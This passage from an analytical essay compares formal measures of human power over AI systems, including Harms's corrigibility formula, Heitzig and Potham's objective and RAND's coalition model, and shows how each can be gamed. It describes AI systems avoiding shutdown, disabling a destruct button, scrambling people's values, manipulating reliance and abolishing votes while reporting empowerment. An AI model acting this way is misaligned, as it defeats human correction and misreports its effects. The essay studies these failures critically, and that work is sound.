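To get a result that holds for every $D$, Turner and colleagues look at the reorderings of $D$, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose the rewards are 0.9 for the park, 0.3 for the school and 0.2 for the clinic. These rewards can be assigned to the three uses in six ways. Foundations have more POWER in the four where the clinic or the school gets 0.9, and topsoil has more in the two where the park gets it.

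The general argument is that every distribution that favours topsoil has a partner that favours foundations. If topsoil has more POWER under some distribution, the park's average reward must be higher than the average of the larger of the clinic's and the school's rewards. Swapping the park's rewards with the school's then gives foundations more POWER. Topsoil therefore can't have more POWER in a majority of the reorderings. Turner and colleagues prove this for any two states where one offers a copy of all the other's useful options. They use a related result to show that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid being shut down.

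The word "most" still involves a choice of weights. Turner and colleagues explain in a footnote that it counts every reordering equally, although some may be more likely than others. If residents have wanted a park for thirty years, the reorderings in which they want a clinic count as much as those that match their wishes. The theorem is useful to someone who knows nothing about the goals in question, and it shows which of two states tends to have more POWER, but not how much more.

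POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best way to get what it wants. Turner and colleagues note that, on this assumption, anyone who could buy the winning lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery. They therefore suggest a version based on the best plan the agent knows. In their example, one path leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but reaching two of them requires picking one exact action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that knows everything has a POWER of 2/3 on the easy path and 3/4 on the difficult one. For an agent that hasn't found the hidden actions, the difficult path gives only 1/2. An online benefits system with forty appeal routes that nobody can find should also be scored by the plans people know.

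### The most favourable actions

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that leaves goals out entirely. They called it empowerment:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Empowerment is based on the mutual information $I(A; S')$ between a person's action $A$ and the state $S'$ some steps later. Griffiths and colleagues used mutual information to measure how specific a cause is. Mutual information depends on the weights $p(a)$ given to the actions, and empowerment uses whichever weights make it largest. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a line can carry. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Foundations therefore give residents 1 bit of empowerment and topsoil gives them 0.

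*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains that equal weights on actions would be a poor substitute for the weights that maximize mutual information, because many actions with the same effect would dominate the calculation. Suppose a control panel has 100 buttons, of which 99 do nothing and one opens a gate. With equal weights the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, reached by putting half the weight on the button that opens the gate. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the maximizing weights differ from the probabilities with which an agent seeking empowerment chooses its actions, so they don't forecast its behavior.

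Even a measure that leaves out goals requires a researcher to decide which features of the future state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. If the sensor for the town records the colour of twenty street lamps, each of which can be white or yellow, a panel for setting the lamps gives residents 20 bits, while choosing between a clinic and a school gives them 1 bit.

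In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an AI system that maximises human empowerment can choose an interface that gives a person broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal, instead of one that lets her attain any goal she might have. They also consider a system that tries to make people's goals as easy as possible to infer from outcomes. It can't tell a working interface from one rewired so that every request produces a wrong outcome, since the outcomes still reveal the requests.

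The researcher must also choose a time horizon. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it does not converge as the horizon grows.

### Orders, wishes and a queen's dinner

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure in 2024 that puts goals back in. He was trying to define a corrigible AI system, meaning one that helps people to correct it and shut it down. His measure asks how much better things turn out, by a person's own standards, when she acts on her own values than when she acts on someone else's:

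$$\text{power}(v) = \mathbb{E}_{v'\sim Q}\left[\,v(d_{v,v'}) - v(d_{v',v'})\,\right]$$

$v$ stands for her values and $v'$ for other values drawn from a distribution $Q$. The outcome $d_{v,v'}$ is what happens if her actions follow $v$ while everything else about her, such as her body language, reflects $v'$. In $d_{v',v'}$, both her actions and everything else reflect $v'$. She judges both outcomes by $v$.

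In Harms's example, a queen called Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time by mistake. Careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other food 15% of the time. She then gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.1775, which is worth 44.5 on average. If her values were drawn at random, every food would be equally likely to arrive, which is worth 13.3 by her actual ratings. Her power is the difference, about 31. With perfect servants, the average rises to 70 and her power to about 57.

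Now suppose the servants read Alice's body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders. She eats pizza every night, but her power is 0, because changing only her orders would not change what she eats.

By Nagel's definition, Alice does have influence, because her preferences cause the outcome. If she came to prefer cake, these servants would bring cake. Harms's measure counts only the influence that people exert through their deliberate actions. An AI system that uses citizens' data to predict what they want and ignores their votes could therefore have a response ratio of 1 and a Harms score of 0. Nagel's approach is better for finding out whose wishes shape policy, and Harms's is better for finding out whether people could still overrule a system that had misread them.

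### When an AI system can change the distribution

Harms considered using people's actual values for $Q$ but rejected the idea. If everyone were certain to keep their present values, $v'$ would always equal $v$, so both the measured power and the variance share would be 0. Suppose instead that Alice keeps her values with probability 0.9 and otherwise adopts random ones. With perfect servants, the comparison dinner is worth $0.9 \times 70 + 0.1 \times 13.3$, or about 64, so her power is about 6. If an AI system scrambled her values so thoroughly that she was unlikely to keep any of the old ones, her power would be about 57. An AI system told to maximise the measure could therefore raise it by making people's values more random.

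Other measures create different incentives:

- An AI system maximising the human share of an outcome's variance could make public opinion more volatile.
- An AI system maximising the average response to people's actual requests could discourage the requests it finds hard to grant, such as appeals to a human official.

Harms fixes $Q$ in advance, so that nothing the AI system does to people can alter it. He gives simpler values more weight, partly because the set of possible values is usually infinite, so they can't all get equal weight. He admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. How simple a value is also depends on the language used to describe it, much as a uniform prior depends on the scale. A simpler value may be one that fewer people hold. For example, far more people have wanted to "keep the village school open until my youngest has left" than to "make as many paperclips as possible",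 but the first takes more words to describe in most languages.

A fixed $Q$ removes the reward for scrambling people's values, but doesn't penalise scrambling them. Harms saw that an AI system might still reshape people's values if doing so happened to increase their power. He therefore multiplied the gain in power by the similarity between the values people have if the system acts and those they would have if it did nothing. He considered this crude, because it would also discourage the system from helping people improve their values, even by discussing the history of philosophy with them.

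In a later essay, Harms reported a worse flaw that he found while working through a toy problem. His formula subtracts the value of the outcome when a person's actions agree with other signs of what she wants, so an AI system can raise its score by making that outcome terrible. For example, it could follow her orders when they conflict with her apparent wishes but cause a disaster when they match.

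Suppose Alice always orders her favourite, and the kitchen can also serve an empty plate, which every set of values in $Q$ rates at −100. Obedient servants give her a power of 80 − 13.3, or about 67. Treacherous servants compare her order with her body language and serve the empty plate if the two agree. The calculation pairs her order for pizza with random body language, which also favours pizza a third of the time, so dinner is worth $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 80 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 100 = 20$ on average. The comparison dinner, where order and body language always agree, is worth −100. Treacherous servants therefore give her a power of 20 − (−100) = 120, almost twice as much as obedient ones. But a real queen's orders and wishes nearly always agree, so treacherous servants would nearly always serve her an empty plate.

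Harms considered two repairs to the formula. Dropping the subtraction would encourage an AI system to fall back on typical simple goals whenever someone's instructions were unclear, and many such goals might involve gathering power. Adding another layer of imagined values would keep the risky minus sign. He advised discarding the formula, though he still thinks corrigibility is a good target. The flaw would appear with any distribution that includes different values, so the simplicity weights aren't the cause. An analyst could still use the formula to score an existing system that wasn't trained to maximise it.

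### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also want AI systems to increase human power, but without any beliefs about what people actually want. They start from a person's capability to attain a goal, which is the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, reduced a little for delay. Their measure of individual power is

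$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = 2$$

$C_h(s,g)$ is person $h$'s capability to attain goal $g$ from state $s$, and the sum is over a chosen set of goals. If she can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits.

Most of the formula follows from axioms. One is neutrality, meaning that only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Another is that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. The exponent $\zeta$ has to be greater than 1 because Heitzig and Potham want to reward reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. They choose $\zeta = 2$ for symmetry, so that a person's power is $\log_2 k$ if she fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs and $-\log_2 k$ if chance alone decides.

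Neutrality between goals amounts to a uniform prior over them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if each goal is equally likely and success has probability $C^{\zeta}$, the score equals $\log_2$ of the number of goals plus $\log_2$ of the probability of success. Unlike an average, the sum doesn't fall when it includes goals that no system could fulfill.

Heitzig and Potham model how people really behave, so their measure accounts for mistakes. An AI system maximising empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible, whereas their system would stop at about $e^{\beta} - 1$, where $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks what she wants. At $\beta = 3$ that is 19 options, from which she picks the right one about 53% of the time. Their system would also sometimes ask for confirmation before acting on an order, in case the order was a mistake.

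Weighting goals equally makes the score depend on how finely someone divides them. In the town, foundations give 1 bit and topsoil 0, so the AI planner lays foundations. If someone replaces the goal "a park" with four goals (a park with oaks, beeches, limes or maples), and residents could have any of them, topsoil gives 2 bits. The planner then switches to topsoil, even though the land and the residents haven't changed.

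| Measure | Foundations | Topsoil, one kind of park | Topsoil, four kinds of park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| POWER, same reward for every kind of park | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Empowerment ignores duplicate actions, such as the 99 useless buttons, but still counts near-duplicate outcomes separately. POWER avoids this problem only in the last row, where the distribution reflects that someone who wants a park with oaks would be almost as happy with limes. The last two rows differ because only the last lets the values of similar outcomes vary together, just as real elections differ from coin tosses because votes vary together.

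Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that someone could exploit this. They suggest an alternative in which every possible state of the world is a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the AI system's model of the world then determines the list, and a model that distinguishes trees more finely than clinics would still give parks more weight. They also suggest replacing the sum with an average over a changing prior, which the AI system would learn from what people seem to want. Such a prior could treat the four parks as one, but because it is learned from people, the AI system can influence it.

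With equal weights, any single goal also adds very little to measured power when there are many goals. A person who can attain 1,024 goals has 10 bits of power. If she could also remove the AI system, she would gain 0.0014 bits. Heitzig and Potham analyse a related case in which a person has 100 bits of power with a robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working if the chance that she pauses it at each step is below about 1 in 11, but it disables a button that would destroy it, unless she is very unlikely to press that button. They aren't sure that disabling the second button is undesirable, because the robot does so only to preserve human power as the formula measures it. Anyone who thinks the public should always be able to remove an AI system would have to give that goal extra weight, which would violate neutrality.

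The measure also has trouble with collective decisions. Suppose 99 people vote yes or no by majority. Heitzig and Potham's method averages the other voters' behaviour over all their possible goals, so assume each of them is equally likely to want either result. One voter is then decisive about 8% of the time and gets the result she wants, yes or no, 54% of the time. Without the discount for delay, her power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.54^2)$, or about −0.8 bits. If an AI system abolished the vote and always imposed "yes", her capability would be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which gives 0 bits. The formula therefore counts abolishing the vote as a gain in power for every voter. In a committee of three, each member has more power by voting than under an imposed result, but in a committee of five, each has slightly less.

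This happens because the exponent penalises uncertainty, and each voter is uncertain about how the other 98 will vote. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that this can be avoided by measuring the capability of groups to attain collective goals. The 99 voters can together bring about either result, so the group has 1 bit with the vote and 0 without it. An AI system that used only the individual scores could take elections away from people and report that it had empowered them.

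### Judging by what a person first wanted

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids a distribution over goals on purpose. Oberman cites critics of POWER, David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney among them, who argue that the choice of prior does much of the work in theorems about power-seeking. The model concerns a person who receives advice from an AI system that can't act in the world itself. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of her behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what she would have done by her own plan. Her power is what she can guarantee:

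$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

$V_u$ is the value she gets from situation $x$, judged by $u$, $\pi$ is her plan, and $\sigma$ is the AI system's choice of messages. The minimum makes this the worst case over what the other drivers might do, as in Pettit's account of freedom, which Oberman cites.

Situations can be compared without weights by saying that one gives a person more power than another if it guarantees her at least as much under every standard $u$. Like Sugden's rule for menus, this leaves many pairs unranked, such as a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can travel. To get a single number, Oberman uses one standard, $u_0$, the person's utility before the advice began.

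In the smallest example, she repeatedly chooses between a demanding task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0, and the AI system advises the easy one. She can guarantee $1 - \varepsilon$ per round. In any round, the system can give up 0.1 of the approval it earns to increase her reliance by 1% of the distance to full reliance, which raises her approval later. For one setting of how much the system values later approval, the best policy never does this in sessions of up to 15 rounds but does in longer ones. In unlimited sessions, the system builds her reliance to about 47%, and her guaranteed value falls from 1 to about 0.53, although her goals have not changed.

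This measure needs a record of what she wanted at the start and an estimate of how she would act alone. Both are hard to obtain for a person and harder for a public. Because the standard is fixed at the start, the AI system can't improve its score by changing her wishes later. But the standard also stays fixed when she changes her mind for good reasons. If a student set out to become a lawyer and, after much thought, preferred teaching, this measure would count her as having lost power. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work.

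Relying on a single standard also allows luck to affect the measure again. If she got the outcome she first wanted regardless of what she did, $W_{u_0}$ would be at its maximum. Comparing situations under every $u$ would reveal this, because she could not guarantee any other outcome she might want.

### Counting coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models who can settle a decision and leaves out goals. The model, written for the research organisation RAND, comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

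In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If all five members are people, all ten coalitions are entirely human. If two are AI systems, only one coalition is entirely human and none is entirely AI. If three are AI systems, one coalition can decide without any person, and people can no longer decide without an AI system. An auditor can work this out from the rules without knowing what anybody wants, as Braham and Holler would recommend. Splitting the park into four kinds doesn't change these counts either.

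Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a small group of people rather than AI systems, which is a reason to track who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

Counting coalitions, however, requires a list of decisions and the options in each. Moon and Boudreaux say that AI can erode human agency in three ways, by removing people from decisions, by giving AI systems a place in them, and through agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people never learn of the options the AI system leaves out. A council of five people could keep all ten of its coalitions while an AI system decided which two of fifty possible budgets it saw. To detect this, an auditor would need to know about the other 48, and so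 would have to decide which budgets count as possible.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. This is easier to measure than the options people never saw, but the override rate depends on what people want. Overrides may become rare because officials have stopped checking the recommendations, or because the recommendations now match their wishes. Giving officials some recommendations they would be expected to reject can distinguish the two cases, but this again requires someone to choose the test preferences.

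## The four choices applied to decisions run by AI

An auditor who picks test preferences for an AI system can take the weights from the same four sources, and her choice can determine which of two systems looks more responsive. Suppose a government is comparing two AI systems that could set its carbon tax. The tax and public demand for it, $h$, are both measured on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is today's level. Each system also has its own driver, such as its developer's aims, which moves the tax independently of public demand and has a variance of 0.01.

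System A follows public demand but never goes more than 0.2 above or below today's level. System B ignores demand up to 0.5 in either direction and follows it exactly beyond that. The part of the tax that depends on people is

$$f_A(h) = \max(-0.2,\ \min(0.2,\ h)) \qquad f_B(h) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |h| \le 0.5 \\ h & \text{if } |h| > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

and the human share of the variance is

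$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(h))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(h)) + 0.01}$$

The auditor has three candidate distributions, each uniform over its range. Demand in her own country has always stayed within 0.1 of today's level. Average demand in other countries runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and the full set of positions runs from −1 to 1. With past demand, A's response is $h$, which has a variance of $0.1^2/3$, or 0.0033, so the human share is $0.0033/0.0133$, or 25%. The same method gives the rest of the table.

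| Source of the weights | Range of demand | Human share, A | Average slope, A | Human share, B | Average slope, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand | −0.1 to 0.1 | 25% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Other countries | −0.4 to 0.4 | 73% | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| All positions | −1 to 1 | 78% | 0.2 | 97% | 0.5 |

B's average slope leaves out the jumps at ±0.5, where the tax moves by 0.5 at once. For a worst case, the auditor finds the smallest response ratio for demands from −1 to 1, starting from today's demand of 0. The ratio is 0.2 for A, because a public that wants 1 gets 0.2, and 0 for B, because a public that wants 0.3 gets 0.

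A therefore beats B on past demand, on other countries' demand and in the worst case, but B beats A when every position has equal weight. The range of positions doesn't need to be very wide for B to beat A. If demand is uniform from $-m$ to $m$, B's share overtakes A's once $m$ passes 0.56, and at that point only about one position in nine lies beyond B's threshold.

The two measures of A also move in opposite directions as the range widens. A's human share rises from 25% to 78%, while its average slope falls from 1 to 0.2. Wider demand pushes the tax to its limits more often, so more of the tax's variation comes from people. But further demand has no effect once the tax is at a limit, so the average slope falls as this happens at more of the positions.

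### What each choice inflated and hid

Measured with past demand, A had a perfect slope because no past request was large enough to reach the cap. Its variance share was only 25%, although it had granted every request in full. Past demand also did not show how B would respond if the public wanted a big change.

Using other countries' preferences nearly tripled A's share, even though half of them would hit the cap. It made no difference to B, since no country's average demand reaches 0.5. The auditor would correctly report that B ignores the public of every country on record, but might wrongly conclude that B ignores everyone.

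The uniform prior inflated B's score the most. B scores 97% even though it does nothing for half of all positions, including every position that any country holds. Variance depends on squared distances, so B's few large moves outweigh the many cases where it doesn't move.

The worst case did not show how A treats ordinary requests. A third system that granted one fifth of every request would also have a smallest response of 0.2, but it would grant only 0.02 of a request for 0.1, which A grants in full. A worst case can also overstate influence if the auditor searches too narrow a set. For example, A's smallest response is 1 if the auditor searches only from −0.1 to 0.1.

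All the nonzero shares also depend on the variance of the systems' own driver, and they would rise to 100% if it never varied.

### Experiments with AI agents that act for people

Researchers have no formula for how a real AI agent's decisions depend on people's preferences, so they vary what people want, or what they tell their agents, and observe the results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry, one set for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a larger bonus if their agents won more of it, and they could rehearse as often as they liked before submitting.

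Participants' individual characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. The agents never learned these characteristics, so they could affect outcomes only through the instructions people wrote. A numerical encoding of the instructions explained 63% of the variation. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, reports a sample of 299 people and attributes about 73% of the variation to who wrote the two sets of instructions.

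None of these figures measures the influence of preferences. Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal so that differences in taste would not affect the results, which means that goals account for none of the variance by design. People differed in how they tried to reach the goal and in how well they did it, a skill that Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency". That skill matters for influence, because someone who can't get an agent to pursue her wishes has less influence than someone with identical wishes who can. But measuring the skill requires comparing people who want the same thing, so the same comparison can't also measure the influence of preferences, which requires people who want different things.

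Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let wishes, instructions and AI models all vary. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers among Anthropic's employees about what they would sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. Their agents then traded real belongings in four parallel markets without consulting them. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

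The choice of model affected the price. In a market with a median price of $12, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or the price, and concluded that model quality mattered much more.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid an estimated $0.56 more, and the p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The experiment therefore can't rule out that aggressive instructions save a buyer as much as a better model does. Anthropic also labeled each person's instructions only as aggressive or not, while Imas and colleagues used an encoding that could pick up any difference in wording.

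Anthropic's adjustment for asking prices may also have removed some human influence. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the gap shrank to about $1 and was not significant. The adjustment makes sense for isolating bargaining style, but an asking price is also part of what a person wants. Some of the $6 will reflect better goods, and some may reflect people who wanted more for similar goods and got it.

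People may also have asked for too narrow a range of styles for differences to show. One participant in Project Deal wanted a friendly agent because the other traders were colleagues and it was important not to seem like a haggler. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) studied entrants in an international competition who refined their prompts over several rounds. Style did matter there, with warm agents doing better overall and dominant ones being good at claiming value for themselves. Contestants trying to win probably explore more strategies than colleagues trading with each other, so we would expect instructions to have a larger effect in the competition even if the agents in both experiments responded to them equally well.

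The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents knew what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. They also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about their participants. If a reader's taste moved from crime novels to poetry, the agent's choices would change only as far as the chat revealed the move.

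Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected how well agents negotiated more than the instructions did. This time Anthropic wrote the instructions, so the comparison depends on how varied its chosen instructions and models were.

Some experiments don't vary human wishes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), AI agents shopped from a catalogue 1,000 times per product category, with the products in a new random order each time, and the researchers compared the market shares that different models produced. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update their beliefs by the rules of probability) in identical bargaining conditions. The language models accepted most offers, the Bayesian agents rejected many, and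 people made concessions out of fairness. Groups that behave this differently could still get similar overall results. Fixing preferences is a good way to compare agents, but it doesn't show how closely an agent would follow a change in what its owner wants.

### A variance share that depends on the sample

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest experimental example of a share of influence that depends on the sample, although its agents did not act on behalf of people. One agent, the holder, starts with $100 and an instruction to keep as much as possible. Another, the requester, tries to raise money from it for a cause. Fifteen agents each played every other agent in both roles, for a total of 1,049 games. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, and the requester's explained 2%.

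Three of the fifteen holders gave away almost nothing. Two others, which Sadab and colleagues had trained on persuasive dialogues, were unusually easy to get money from. Without these five agents, the split was 22% for the holder and 4% for the requester, so the ratio fell from about 25 to about 5 even though the remaining agents' behavior had not changed.

Holders mattered more in every such cut, which is a good reason to believe that conclusion. The size of the gap is much less certain and depends on the measure. Changing the holder shifted the average transfer by up to 84 percentage points of the endowment, while changing the requester shifted it by up to 25, so on that measure the holder matters a little over three times as much.

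Sadab and colleagues also varied one instruction, so that the requester spoke for a single identifiable person in need half the time and for a group in a crisis the other half. This changed the messages considerably. Requesters named a protagonist in 80% of turns when speaking for one person and 44% when speaking for a group. Yet holders gave 19.8% of their money for the person and 22.0% for the group, and the instruction explained about 0.1% of the variance. Unlike Anthropic, Sadab and colleagues tested directly whether the effect was small, and could rule out any effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

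Every holder had the same instruction, so the experiment cannot show how much instructions matter to such agents. Holders still behaved differently, with some refusing the opening request in 27% of games and others in all of them. To find out whether owners control their money, researchers would have to tell some holders to be generous and others to keep everything. The experiment does show that training can change how an agent carries out an unchanged instruction. Qwen3-8B gave away 12% of its money before the training on persuasive dialogues and 84% afterwards. An owner who still wanted to keep the money would have lost most of her influence over it, but the share of variance attributed to instructions would be zero both before and after, because the instruction never varied.

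### Picking a flattering distribution

Both developers could promote their systems using correct figures. The developer of system A could tell the government that its system gives people exactly what they ask for, and cite an average slope of 1 on the country's own record. If a critic brought up the cap, the developer could switch to the human share and report 73% or 78%. B's developer would recommend a uniform prior as the neutral choice and report 97%.

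With more freedom over the weights, they could raise A's human share further, but not above 80%. A's response always lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its variance can't exceed 0.04. The share reaches 80% if demand is always at least 0.2 away from today's level, equally often above and below. A's slope is then 0 everywhere, so A gets its highest human share when small changes in what the public wants have no effect.

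B's developer can get a 50% share for people by putting very little weight on large demands. Suppose 97.2% of the weight is on positions that B ignores and 2.8% is split evenly between demands of −0.6 and 0.6. The variance of B's response is then $0.028 \times 0.36$, or about 0.01, which gives people a 50% share. Readers who saw only the score could not tell that B ignored 97% of the preferences in the test.

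Assumptions about the AI side are less noticeable. If A's developer claimed that its system's own driver had a variance of 0.0025 instead of 0.01, the human share on past demand would rise from 25% to 57% without any change to the preference distribution. A rival could also overstate the variance to make A look bad.

An analyst can make such a choice in good faith if she tries several ranges and reports the one that looks sensible, since that may be the one that matches what she already believes. Companies also tend to notice the results that suit them. Anthropic, which sells models, reported that the model mattered more than the instructions. eLLMo, which sells detailed specifications for simulated buyers, draws the opposite lesson from Imas and colleagues, that "who writes the prompt matters more than which model runs it". By eLLMo's own account, every agent in that experiment ran on the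 same model, so the 73% figure can't support a comparison between prompts and models. Imas's slides do report that better models made little difference, which is better evidence for eLLMo's claim. Anthropic described its result as a warning that people with weaker agents might lose out without noticing, and it acknowledged the tension with Imas and colleagues in a footnote.

### Publishing the response curve

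A developer has less room to choose if it has to publish the system's responses instead of a score. For the two carbon tax systems, a short table would do:

| Public demand | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax under A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tax under B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The full curves show A's cap and B's indifference to small demands, and readers can apply whatever weights they think right. With the curves and the variance of the systems' own driver, they can also compute every share and slope given above. Sadab and colleagues similarly reported the average transfer for each of the 210 ordered pairs of agents, so a reader who thinks the specially trained agents are irrelevant can leave them out.

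An auditor can measure an AI system's curve by running the system many times, as Anthropic did with its trading floors. But the curve is simple only when there is one policy and one kind of demand. With ten policy questions and five levels of demand on each, there are nearly ten million combinations, and the auditor has to choose which to test. If the system's own driver changes how the system responds to people, she needs a separate curve for each value of that driver.

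A sudden change can also fall between the tested points. An auditor who tried only demands of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would see no response from B. Abrupt behaviour seems to be common in AI agents. In Sadab and colleagues' games, holders whose first gift was $5 or less ended up giving everything 4% of the time, compared with 95% for those whose first gift was over $50.

Publishing B's curve can also change what people ask for. Residents who want a tax of 0.3 would have a reason to demand 0.51. An honest request would leave the tax at 0, which is 0.3 from what they want, while a request for 0.51 would produce a tax of 0.51, which is only 0.21 away. The auditor's record of demand would soon contain many large requests, and B's measured share would rise although nobody's wishes had changed. This is a reason to fix B rather than keep the curve secret, since lobbyists would probably work it out anyway.

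### Fixing the distribution in advance

Researchers who run experiments often register their analysis before they see the data, so that they can't search for a method that gives the result they want. Sadab and colleagues, for example, could have announced which agents they would include in the main estimate. An auditor could likewise publish her preference distribution before testing a system. This prevents anyone from trying twenty distributions and reporting the best, and makes scores from different years comparable.

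Advance notice does little if the developer chooses the distribution, because developers know their own systems. A's developer can tell that small demands suit A without seeing any scores. Someone else has to choose the distribution, preferably before the system exists.

Developers can also game a published distribution. If the auditor announced that she would test demands from −0.1 to 0.1, a developer could lower A's cap from 0.2 to 0.1 without losing points, although the public would lose half the range over which A responds. The auditor can guard against this by announcing only the method and drawing the test demands at random once the system is final, with some far outside the historical range.

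Weights that stay fixed for years can also go out of date. If public demand moved to 0.4 while the test still covered −0.1 to 0.1, A would keep its perfect slope. The auditor could add new demands in a separate score and leave the old series unchanged.

### Several distributions

Borgonovo and colleagues examine what an analyst can do when she can't settle on one distribution. She can compute the indices under each one and report them all, as in the first table of this comparison for A and B. A conclusion that holds under every distribution on the list needs no argument about weights. For the carbon tax, "A always responds to small demands" holds under all of them, but "people have more influence over A than over B" does not.

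Alternatively, she can give each distribution a probability and combine them into a mixture. Under the mixture, the variance of the outcome has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_m p_m \mathrm{Var}_m(Y) + \sum_m p_m \left(\mathbb{E}_m[Y] - \bar{Y}\right)^2$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability of distribution $m$, $\mathrm{Var}_m$ and $\mathbb{E}_m$ are the variance and the average under that distribution, and $\bar{Y}$ is the overall average. The first part, which Borgonovo and colleagues call structural, is the average of the separate variances. The second comes from differences between the distributions' average outcomes.

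The mixture gives one answer, but it can be a surprising one. With a probability of one third on each of the auditor's three distributions, the second part is zero, because all three are centred on 0. The results are:

| How the three distributions are combined | Human share, A | Human share, B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three shares | 58% | 32% |
| Share under the mixture | 68% | 91% |

B has no response under two of the three distributions but still ranks first under the mixture. The mixture adds variances before computing a share, so the widest distribution dominates. B ranks first whenever the widest distribution has more than about 5.5% of the probability and the other two split the rest evenly. An auditor who chose equal probabilities as a compromise between the three sources would in effect be choosing the uniform prior over all positions.

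The second part of the variance can also mislead. Suppose a system follows public demand exactly, and two analysts agree that demand varies by 0.1 in either direction but disagree about whether it centres on 0 or 0.4. With equal probabilities, the disagreement contributes a variance of 0.04, twelve times as much as the variation they agree on. If the auditor counts it as human influence, people appear to have more influence only because the analysts disagree. She should report that part separately, which the formula makes easy.

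Borgonovo and colleagues note that using multiple distributions has become common but is controversial among sensitivity analysts. Using more distributions isn't automatically fairer, because a developer asked for several could supply five that all lie inside A's cap.

### Bounds

The auditor can report an interval instead of assigning probabilities to the distributions. In *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities*, Schöbi and Sudret (2017) developed interval-valued Sobol' indices for engineering models whose inputs have uncertain distributions. They describe each input by a probability box, which sets lower and upper limits on the probability that the input falls below any given value. In the version they use, the analyst knows the shape of the distribution but gives only a range for its parameters, such as its mean or spread. The interval runs from the smallest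 to the largest value of the index over that range.

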